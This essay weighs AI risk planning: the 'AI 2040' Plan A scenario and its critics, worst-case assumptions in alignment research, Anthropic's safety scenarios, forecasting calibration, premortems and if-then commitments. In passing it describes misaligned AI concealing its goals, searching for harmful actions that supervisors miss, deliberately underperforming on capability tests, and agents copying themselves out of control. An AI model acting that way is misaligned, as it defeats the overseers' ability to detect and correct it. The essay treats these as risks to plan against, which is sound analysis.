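Two plans with the same assumptions can have very different prospects, depending on whether every part must succeed. Suppose a plan has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and success on all five is worth 100 units. If any single failure makes the plan worthless, it is worth about 33 units on average. If each part provides 20 units by itself, the average is 80.

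### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project calls this "Plan A" and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who did some of the writing for the plan but is not listed as an author, explains how the delay would work. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to be able to catch the other cheating. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres where the other side can send inspectors. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

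In the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping mid-decade at about the level of top human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and have them work on alignment for several years. Once people are confident that AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs ultimate control over things like nuclear weapons.

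The authors want a long delay because some failures could stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explains that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and conceal its goals, so developers couldn't just fix problems as they appeared and might have to stop and start again several times.

But the project aims to avoid waiting indefinitely. Arms treaties tend to break down after a few years or decades. Somebody could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to develop dangerous AI in secret, which would take more than ten years by the project's calculations. And as chips and algorithms improve, secret projects will become easier to hide.

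The authors call all this a recommendation because they don't expect it to happen. They give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopt it, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people will not solve alignment in time. He argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it's still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

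*AI 2027* had the opposite purpose. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a footnote from it in which its authors deny mixing prediction with recommendation and say they hope the events they describe never happen.

### Where the optimism is

According to Alexander, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that is in their interest. This is a large favourable assumption, but it is labelled and confined to one country. The scenario isn't meant to forecast American policy, and using it that way would be a serious mistake.

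Other assumptions are harder to see. In a comment on the announcement, one reader said the scenario seems to assume that American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader also found it strange that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, given how unpopular those companies are.

The Bayesian Investor blog's review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), largely endorses the plan but gives about a 70% chance to each of two hoped-for outcomes: that the plan would lead to a world with many roughly equal AI systems and none dominant, and that reliable lie detection would arrive in time. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 49%, before counting the many political decisions that also have to go right.

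In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that he had confused a hard problem with an unrealistic plan. But the problem could be hard and the plan also unrealistic. If every solution is unlikely to work, even the best one is, and a government should adopt it while preparing for it to fail.

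Ryan Greenblatt has a better answer to the multiplication problem. He agrees that Plan A isn't likely to happen, but thinks partial or badly executed versions would still do a lot of good. Inspections and open research could help even if the two governments never agreed on a common limit. On that view, Plan A is more like the plan worth 80 units than the one worth 33.

Its most worrying assumption may be that the agreement will last. Both countries would keep building data centres during the delay, adding computing power that the researcher Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. If the agreement then collapsed, they could race to superintelligence with far more computing power than they have today.

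Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% with no agreement, 10% with an agreement that lasts, and 70% with one that collapses. An agreement would then reduce the risk only if it had better than a one in three chance of lasting. Planners who assumed it would last "because otherwise we are doomed" would overlook the possibility that a failed agreement is worse than none.

To address this problem, the authors want each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapses, so that both go back to roughly where they began. The Bayesian Investor reviewer also doubts that a collapse would be as dangerous as Davidson fears, because people would have learned more about alignment by then.

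### Likely, desirable or merely feasible

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, calls it an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. The authors included some events because they want them to happen and others because they seem realistic, and Ngo complains that readers can't tell which are which.

Ngo's clearest example is the handover of control in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or a good outcome they think they can persuade people to accept. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand over control a year later. Ngo finds this extremely abrupt and doubts that most people could understand the change in time to consent to it. The authors might agree with him and think nothing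 slower is feasible, but this isn't clear from the story.

The date 2040 could easily mislead a planner, who might read it as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, a target to meet, or the earliest date anyone should accept. A planner who reads it as a forecast would mistake a plan for urgent action for a reason to relax, although its authors expect superintelligence around 2030 unless governments act.

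Mowshowitz reports that Thomas Larsen, replying for the project, pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, and that the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Alexander goes further. He says that AI takes off soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should wait.

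A determined reader can learn from these replies what the authors want, but having to look outside the story for it supports Ngo's objection. Ngo had advised the authors to remove every date after the agreement, since the right pace would depend on how alignment research went and what citizens voted for. Mowshowitz thinks that would have been worse. He argues that a story has to follow one path and that critics would have ridiculed a plan with no dates.

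Ngo also worries about assumptions that are too gloomy. The scenario begins with the United States and China in a race, and he thinks that treating the race as natural could help cause it. He expects AI to create so much political trouble inside each country that both governments become cautious. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a scenario has to acknowledge it. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had moved some way towards Ngo's position and was saying that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

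A plan can also change what people consider feasible. Ngo fears that Plan A has made slower deals look unrealistic by presenting very fast progress as the most cautious deal available. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather shut down superintelligence development altogether. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project accepted that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". It had recommended against one mainly because it expected the agreement to break down.

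### Preparing for success without predicting it

In the same discussion, a commenter defended planning for unlikely good luck as "playing to our outs". In card games, an "out" is a card that would save a losing hand. A player with only one out should play as if it's coming, because she will lose without it no matter how she plays.

The commenter puts the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 98% if AI companies carry on as they are. For someone who believes that, the reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify which way of avoiding that outcome to plan for. The commenter wants to prepare for a sudden surge of political will by planning to restrict the spread of AI research, whereas Plan A would make the same research public.

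Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people should spend less time estimating the odds of success. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he distinguishes spectators, who estimate those odds, from participants, who look for ways to succeed. A participant starts with a good outcome and works backwards to find out what it would require.

A superintelligence could exploit any flaw in the world's software. To prevent this, engineers would probably need to prove mathematically that important programs do only what they should. Proving this for so many programs would probably require AI. Someone who wants a secure world can therefore start building AI tools for such proofs today, without predicting that everything else will go well.

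Drexler adds a version of the doom argument. He argues that superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters", so powerful AI will be able to help with the remaining problems in every future that matters. He calls this realism and says he isn't an optimist.

Some problems in AI risk depend on each other. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence is steerable and, if it is, a 90% chance that it can make the world's software secure. Engineers planning the software project can use the 90% figure if the project would be useless without steerable superintelligence. A government deciding whether it needs another defence should use the 36% chance that both are true.

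The argument's weak point is its claim that "nothing else matters", which is true only if someone is bound to build superintelligence. If governments can delay or refuse to build it, they most need to do so when nobody could steer it. Drexler's assumption leaves out those cases, which Soares's proposed shutdown is meant to address.

Participants still need some estimate of the odds. Someone with enough money to prepare only one of two options has to estimate which is more likely to be needed. But Drexler's method may reveal options that forecasters overlook. He points out that a good future now requires several unprecedented successes, so it looks unrealistic and few people study it.

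A think tank can also plan for several futures instead of assuming one. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Each has two endings, so an official can test a proposed law against ten outcomes. The law may do well in all ten, or it may help only when a single company is far ahead.

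### Assuming the worst

Some alignment researchers instead assume that whatever can go wrong will. They have several reasons, which justify different amounts of pessimism.

One unfavourable assumption is that the AI may be working against the researchers. Suppose 99.9% of the actions open to an AI are harmless. That is reassuring if the AI chooses at random, but an AI looking for a harmful action that its supervisors will miss will search the remaining 0.1%, so the researchers need a defence that covers all of it.

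This reasoning doesn't apply to every danger. Training may produce an unsafe AI without anything pushing it in that direction. If half the systems that training could produce are safe and all are equally likely, the researchers have an even chance of getting a safe one, whereas they would have no chance if an enemy chose the system.

Another reason to plan on unfavourable assumptions comes from cryptography. Designers of secret codes assume that a spy reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that survives this will also work in easier conditions. Similarly, alignment researchers sometimes look for methods that would work even if nobody could examine a model's internal calculations. They want an alternative to relying on tools for examining them, although they don't think the tools will be unavailable.

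Small risks also add up. A spy, a disgruntled employee or a careless intern might corrupt an AI's training data. It therefore makes sense for some people to work on preventing failures that are individually unlikely.

A last reason depends on where extra work does the most good. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more work, a little extra work raises the chance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

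A researcher who expects things to go well should pay attention to the possibility that alignment is harder than she thinks, because her work could then change the outcome. For the same reason, one who expects disaster should pay attention to the possibility that it's easier. This reasoning can justify either a favourable or an unfavourable assumption, depending on what the researcher initially expected.

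She also has to consider how likely each possibility is. If there is a 2% chance that the odds are even and a 98% chance that the probability of success is 10%, she should spend far more of her time on the second case (0.98 × 0.09 is about 18 times 0.02 × 0.25). And if most of her colleagues are already working on the even-odds case, she may achieve more elsewhere.

The main objection to worst-case assumptions is that most of them make the problem unsolvable. For instance, current techniques probably cannot produce a language model that no attacker can ever trick. More generally, no machine-learning method can guarantee good predictions if the future might be unrelated to its training data. A team that insists on a guarantee may reject a method that would have worked well enough, or conclude that nothing can be done.

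Researchers can choose carefully what to be pessimistic about. A team building a test for hidden capabilities has to assume that a model may deliberately do badly, because a test that ignored this possibility would be useless. The team doesn't have to assume that the model can alter the test results after they are recorded. If that seems possible, the team should treat it as a separate assumption with its own probability.

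### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic took a middle course in its March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety. It said it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and divided the possibilities into three broad scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient, and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce more immediate harms |
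| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a major scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers and develop safe ways to train AI |
| Pessimistic | People can't control AI systems much more capable than themselves | Collect evidence of this and warn the world not to build them |

Anthropic said it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to rule it out. This is much weaker than assuming the worst, because it allows a company to keep looking for a solution. A company that was sure there was none should stop.

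Anthropic acknowledged that the pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. Suppose a researcher gives the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios a one in three chance each. She thinks today's models would have a 90% chance of behaving well in the optimistic scenario and a 50% chance in the intermediate one, where the problems are visible. In the pessimistic scenario she puts the chance at 80%, because the problems haven't yet appeared or the models conceal them.

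If the models do behave well, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the optimistic scenario to 41% and the pessimistic one to 36%, and lowers the intermediate one to 23%. Good behaviour therefore makes her more hopeful about an easy solution but also slightly more worried that there is none, so she would prepare for the wrong thing if she treated it simply as good news.

People at Anthropic have kept using this approach. Later in 2023, Chris Olah, one of its founders, replaced the three scenarios with a continuous scale of difficulty, whose landmarks included the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at the company, used Olah's scale to explain why he was still very worried. He thought current models were fairly well aligned, but he expected the hardest problems to come later,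 when people had to supervise systems more capable than themselves and train them on long tasks that might reward seeking power.

Hubinger was giving his own view. The scale doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to move Anthropic from one scenario to another. Anthropic also earns its money by building the systems it would have to oppose in the pessimistic scenario. If it waits until the evidence arrives to decide how much is enough, it will decide under commercial pressure, which is one reason to set the triggers for a pause beforehand.

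## Whether calibration reduces complacency

Any trigger for a pause, like any budget, depends on someone's probability estimates. If planners are too optimistic, the obvious remedy is to calibrate their forecasts better, so that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

It's less obvious that better calibration would make people prepare more. A better forecast would have helped Marta, who put a 20% risk at 5%, but not Piet, who estimated the risk correctly and still turned the programme down. Calibration reduces under-preparation only if it improves forecasts and people act on the better forecasts. There is fairly good evidence that some methods improve forecasts, but very little that better forecasts lead to more preparation.

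### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Marta and Piet each forecast the same ten possible accidents, and two of them happen. Marta gave every accident a 5% chance and Piet gave every accident 20%:

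Marta: (2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 = 0.1825

Piet: (2 × 0.80² + 8 × 0.20²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

Piet's estimate of the risk is four times Marta's, but his Brier score is only 12% better. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between her forecast and the observed frequency. The Brier score takes no account of how a forecast will be used, so the two would look similarly skilled on a league table even though only Piet's forecast justifies their accident programme.

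The Brier score does reward honesty. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes it as "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Piet believes 20% but reports 5% to please his minister, his expected score is 0.1825 instead of 0.16, and lower scores are better. He may still report 5% if he cares more about pleasing the minister than about his score.

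Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose a third official, Noor, gave five of the accidents a 40% chance and the rest 0%. The two accidents that happened were both among the five, so she is as well calibrated as Piet. But she scores 0.12, because she could also tell the more dangerous cases from the safer ones. Forecasters call this skill resolution. Noor's forecasts are more useful to a planner than Piet's because they show where to spend the money.

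Scores are much less informative about rare events. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening in each of 100 independent trials, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it never happens. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. If no accident happens, the forecaster who understated the risk tenfold gets the better score. If one accident happens, the correct forecaster does better, but only slightly, with a mean Brier score of 0.00990 against 0.00998 (lower is better).

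A hundred trials without an accident don't rule out a risk as high as 3% per trial, because at that risk a hundred trials would still produce no accidents about 5% of the time.

### What an hour of training can do

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which university teams forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its volunteers during the tournaments.

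Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the tournament's first two years. They randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in building scenarios, or no training. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught volunteers to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both kinds of training made forecasts more accurate over the following months.

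*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the experiment. The table gives average scores for people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. The tournament used the original Brier score, which is twice as large as the common version for yes-or-no questions, so someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| Tournament year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
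|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first year's improvement is about equivalent to consistently giving the right answer a 56% chance instead of 54%. That is impressive for less than an hour's work, but it wouldn't often change a decision about a single programme.

Training improved both calibration and resolution, though the trained volunteers were still overconfident. When volunteers said 100% early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to volunteers failing to update, since forecasts of 100% made near the end were right about 90% of the time.

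Working in a team helped more than training. In the middle weeks of the second year's questions, untrained people working alone scored 0.39, trained people working alone 0.36, and trained teams 0.28. Superforecasters, whom the researchers had picked for their first-year results and placed in elite teams, scored 0.19. They also revised their forecasts more often, making nearly eight predictions per question, compared with between one and two for people working alone.

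These teams seem to have avoided the kind of shared denial that Bénabou modelled. But their members had little to lose if a forecast was bad news, and a public ranking rewarded them for accuracy. An AI company's employees may have a lot to lose from bad news and no ranking to reward accurate forecasts.

Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no named principle. This supports taking the outside view, but the forecasters chose when to use it, and they may have done so on easier questions with a good record of similar cases. Forecasts linked to "post-mortem analysis" scored much worse, at 1.04, almost certainly because people write post-mortems after they've been wrong.

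### Learning from similar projects

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. A planner finds a group of similar past projects, looks up how far each one overran, and uses the spread of results to correct the new estimate.

Suppose the team building a test for hidden capabilities expects to take eight months. Its organisation has records of ten similar projects. Five finished within 1.4 times their original estimates, eight finished within 1.8 times, and one was abandoned. If the new project is like the old ones, the team has an even chance of finishing within about eleven months and an 80% chance of finishing within a little over fourteen. It also has about a one in ten chance of never finishing, which the team probably left out of its plan.

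In 2004, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues prepared corrections like these for the British Department for Transport. They calculated that the promoters of a rail project should add 40% to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

In at least one direct comparison, reference class forecasting gave the best predictions of both project cost and time. In 2016, the project-management researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare it with computer simulation and a standard method that extrapolates from a project's progress so far.

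Even a more accurate budget is only a forecast, and contractors may spend the extra money because it's available. Promoters who know that officials will add 57% can also start with a lower figure. The correction works best when someone with no stake in approval keeps the records and applies it.

AI safety teams could check much of their own planning against past projects, since organisations have often secured computer networks, trained inspectors and built software tests. A laboratory that expects to finish its security programme in a year might learn from other laboratories that such programmes take twenty months. It could then start earlier or reduce the programme to what it can finish in time. But there may be no adequate record to consult for the arrival of advanced AI itself, as Kahneman and Tversky's leukaemia example suggests.

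### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem doesn't need records. In the version popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader of a project announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone separately writes down reasons for the imaginary failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They read these out in turn, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. During a premortem for one military project, a member who had been silent until then said that the team's software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

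In 2007, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The figure, which people have repeated ever since, comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study found something weaker. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so a team that lists thirteen dangers instead of ten may have added three that don't matter.

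Later experiments measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 study in which Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students assessing a response to a computer security breach, compared with students who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

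Lowering confidence can make calibration worse. If a plan has a 90% chance of working, a team that lowers its estimate from 80% to 60% has become less accurate. To tell whether calibration improved, the researchers would need to see how the plans turned out, but these plans were never put into practice.

Veinott and her colleagues also found that the premortem group regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. That renewed confidence is reasonable if someone carries out the solutions. But a safety team could easily list solutions, feel much better about its plan and then never carry them out.

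The best evidence in Collins's review is a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned them to small teams, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The premortem teams were also more likely to identify the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

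A premortem comes closer to what a laboratory needs. One on an AI security plan might reveal that the night staff share a password, and someone could fix this the next day even if the team never agreed on the probability of a theft.

### Pessimistic scenarios and warnings about bias

In experiments published in 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues found that imagining things going wrong mostly didn't lead people to predict later finishing dates. They asked people to describe pessimistic scenarios for completing their own tasks, sometimes along with optimistic ones. People considered the pessimistic scenarios less plausible and largely disregarded them, so their predictions became no more accurate.

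Making the pessimistic scenario more plausible didn't help either. But people did consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long someone else would take. Newby-Clark and his colleagues concluded that people have a motive to ignore them when the work is their own.

This may explain why scenario training, which included imagining plausible best and worst cases, worked in the forecasting tournament, where volunteers were forecasting other people's elections and wars. It also suggests a simple improvement for a safety team, which could write down its worst case and have someone outside the team set the completion date.

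Asking directly for a worst-case date works better, as it did with Buehler's thesis students.

Other simple exercises have also had disappointing results. An earlier study reported that students became less overconfident about an upcoming exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, and advise caution about the original result until there are more replication attempts.

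Hu and Simmons (2023) tested the idea that people become less overconfident if they give a probability distribution instead of a single answer. To their surprise, giving a distribution usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Planners still need distributions, but they shouldn't assume that carefully constructing one corrects a forecaster's bias.

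The easiest remedy is to tell people about the bias. In their climate study, Kube and colleagues showed one group a clip explaining that people underestimate distant risks, followed by part of a talk by Tali Sharot about optimistic updating. The intervention took less than seven minutes. The researchers then tested whether people had become less inclined to favour good news and, four weeks later, whether they reported greener behaviour.

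Neither updating nor behaviour changed significantly more in some video groups than in others (p = 0.136 for updating and p = 0.780 for behaviour). The leaning towards good news shrank between the first and second halves of the task in every group, including the one that watched a comedy about football. If the researchers had tested only the group that learned about optimism, they might have credited the video with the improvement.

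The test was weak because it used only one short video and the bias was small to begin with. Still, the result agrees with the older research that Chang and colleagues review, in which just telling people about biases was the least effective approach. People seem to do better when they learn a procedure, such as looking up similar cases, and get feedback on the results.

### From a better forecast to more preparation

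None of this shows that better forecasts make people prepare more. Mellers et al. and Chang et al. scored the accuracy of forecasts about elections and wars, and the forecasters had no part in preparing for those events.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants had to predict basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solve anagrams. Some then imagined failing and listed the reasons. Others imagined succeeding, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Afterwards, participants had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

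People who imagined failure became less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined success, but they were no more likely to take action. They were also more inclined to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather.

This suggests one reason why a less optimistic forecast might not lead to more work. If the same exercise convinces a planner that the danger depends on luck or on a foreign government, she will expect her spending to achieve less and may reasonably cut it. An AI laboratory that runs a premortem could guard against this by asking for at least one cause of failure that its own staff could remove.

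Basketball predictions are very different from AI policy, though, and the work was a conference poster that doesn't report how large an effect on action it could have missed. It is only a reason not to assume that lower confidence leads to more effort.

Daniel Kahneman often told a story about having a good forecast and ignoring it. In the 1970s, he was working with a team in Israel on a school textbook about judgement and decision-making. The members' estimates of when they would finish centred on about two years, and one member, an expert on curricula, gave much the same estimate as the others. Kahneman then asked him how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

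The team discussed this briefly and carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took eight years, and Kahneman later wrote that they should have given up that day.

Better information sometimes leads to better decisions. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, people who saw the probability of freezing made better choices about when to pay for salt. But they faced the same choice repeatedly, knew what it would cost and soon found out whether they had been right. A minister deciding whether to fund AI inspectors might make the choice once, with only a rough idea of the costs, and leave office before anyone knows whether it was right.

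People can also improve their decisions about salt by using less of it on nights when the roads are unlikely to freeze, so better decisions didn't necessarily mean more salting.

To find out whether calibration reduces complacency, researchers would need to train some planners and then compare what each one spends with what her own estimates justify. Training might lead Marta to raise her estimate to 20%. If she then funded the programme, the training would have worked. If she still did nothing, her inaction would now be complacency, where before it had been an honest mistake.

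Piet's ministry could use the same comparison without waiting for an experiment. Whenever he turns the programme down, it could print his expected saving beside the cost and ask him to write a sentence explaining his decision, even if his only reason is that the budget round was exhausting.

### When a better forecast is less alarming

Calibration corrects excessive fear as well as excessive optimism. Suppose an AI safety adviser gives a 90% chance to each of ten incidents and only two of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.65, far worse than Marta's 0.1825. If she corrects her forecasts to 20%, her best budget in the earlier model falls by about a quarter, and she will be right to do less.

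A lower forecast can even end someone's complacency without changing what he does. If better evidence convinced Piet that the risk was 5%, he would be right to turn the programme down. A campaign that judged calibration training by how much it raised spending would count this as a failure.

People with excellent forecasting records tend to be less worried about AI than specialists are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters' records are a reason to trust them, but success in forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI, since they thought AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it has since done.

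The habits that make people good at forecasting geopolitics could contribute to complacency about advanced AI. Mellers and colleagues warned their scenario trainees against predicting too much change, which is good advice about governments and borders over a few months. The same advice could lead forecasters to underestimate change in a technology that might improve itself.

An estimate based on past frequencies depends on what the forecaster counts, so starting from them doesn't settle the matter. If something hasn't happened in n years, a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of it happening next year at 1 ÷ (n + 2). If she counts from 1956, when AI research got its name, 70 years without a catastrophe give an estimate of 1.4%. If she counts only the four years or so since ChatGPT came out, because earlier systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the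 estimate is 17%. Neither figure deserves much trust, and being good at the arithmetic doesn't help her choose which period to use.

A correct forecast can also be reassuring only because its deadline is closer, even if the danger hasn't changed. One tournament question, asked on 1 September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by 31 December. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for four months, and correctly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. But if the danger was constant, the chance in any single month was about 5% throughout.

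On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. Those are roughly the scores for constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, and one surprise doesn't prove that either forecast was unreasonable. But a coastguard commander who had relaxed as the forecast probability fell would have mistaken the shorter time left on the question for a drop in the danger at sea. AI planners could make the same mistake with any question that has a fixed end date, such as whether a serious accident will happen before 2030.

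### A good record and a first catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 questions about AI developments in the next few months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by March, and her calibration is excellent. A ministry then asks her for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, and she says 2%.

Her record deserves some weight, because it shows that she follows the evidence and doesn't exaggerate what she knows. But most of her 100 questions were probably ones that well-informed people could disagree on, with forecasts between 20% and 80%. Perhaps only five were about events she considered as unlikely as 2%, and none of those happened. If events she calls 2% likely actually happen 10% of the time, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five happened. The ministry therefore can't determine from her record whether to base its programme on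 2% or 10%.

She also became well calibrated with the help of feedback. The Good Judgment questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the volunteers could see their scores change as the questions were resolved. Nobody has received feedback on a forecast of an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would lose nothing by giving it a probability of zero.

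The causes may also differ. She can predict test scores fairly well by extending a trend. But a first catastrophe might depend on an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. In that case, the evidence that helps her answer short-term questions would mislead her about the catastrophe.

The ministry could ask her to break the forecast into steps, some of which will have answers soon. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that within three years AI agents will be able to copy themselves to outside computers without help. If they can, she gives a 40% chance that a company will deploy such agents widely, and if one does, a 10% chance that people will lose control of them with catastrophic results. Multiplied together, these give her 2%.

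Within three years, the ministry will know whether she was right about the agents' abilities, and it can compare many such forecasts with what happened. This might show that she consistently expects new abilities too late. But the last step affects the total risk just as much. If her 10% for that step should be 1%, the total risk is 0.2%, and if it should be 50%, the total risk is 10%. The ministry would have to decide how much to prepare without having tested her forecasts on the step she knows least about.

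## Whether committing in advance to pessimistic scenarios works

If nobody can test the ministry's 2% forecast, the ministry could decide now what it will do when certain warning signs appear. This is an advance commitment, a decision made before the event and deliberately made hard to reverse. It might have helped Piet, who had the right estimate but still turned the programme down. Before the budget round, he could have promised to fund the programme whenever the estimated risk passed 10%.

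People tend to disregard pessimistic scenarios that they only imagine. A commitment should work even on a day when the danger doesn't feel real.

### Danger signs and burdens of proof

An if-then rule pairs a danger sign with an action. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) describes a version for AI companies, in which a company whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models once one of its models can do hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and not to resume until its computers can withstand a professional break-in.

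People who disagree about timelines can agree on a rule like this because, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out, they only have to accept that a certain situation would call for certain protections. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed rules, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. But agreement may come easily because some signatories expect never to have to act on it. For example, an executive who thinks dangerous AI hacking is thirty years away can promise almost any protection against it.

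The other kind of commitment reverses the burden of proof. The company assumes that its system is dangerous until it has shown otherwise, usually in a safety case, a practice that comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

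The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Its test gives a clear alarm for 5 of the dangerous models, an unclear result for 4 and a clean result for 1. Of the 90 safe models, 60 get a clean result and 30 an unclear one.

If the laboratory holds models back only after a clear alarm, it releases 5 dangerous models and delays no safe ones. If it instead requires a clean result before release, it releases 1 dangerous model and delays 30 safe ones. Reversing the burden of proof in this way prevents 4 dangerous releases but causes 30 needless delays, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily do that much harm, but releasing one that is sometimes rude would not.

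### The parts of a rule

Even a sensible rule can fail if one part is weak. The table shows what weak and strong parts of the laboratory's hacking rule might look like.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | The model is "too capable" | The model can do eight-hour hacking tasks |
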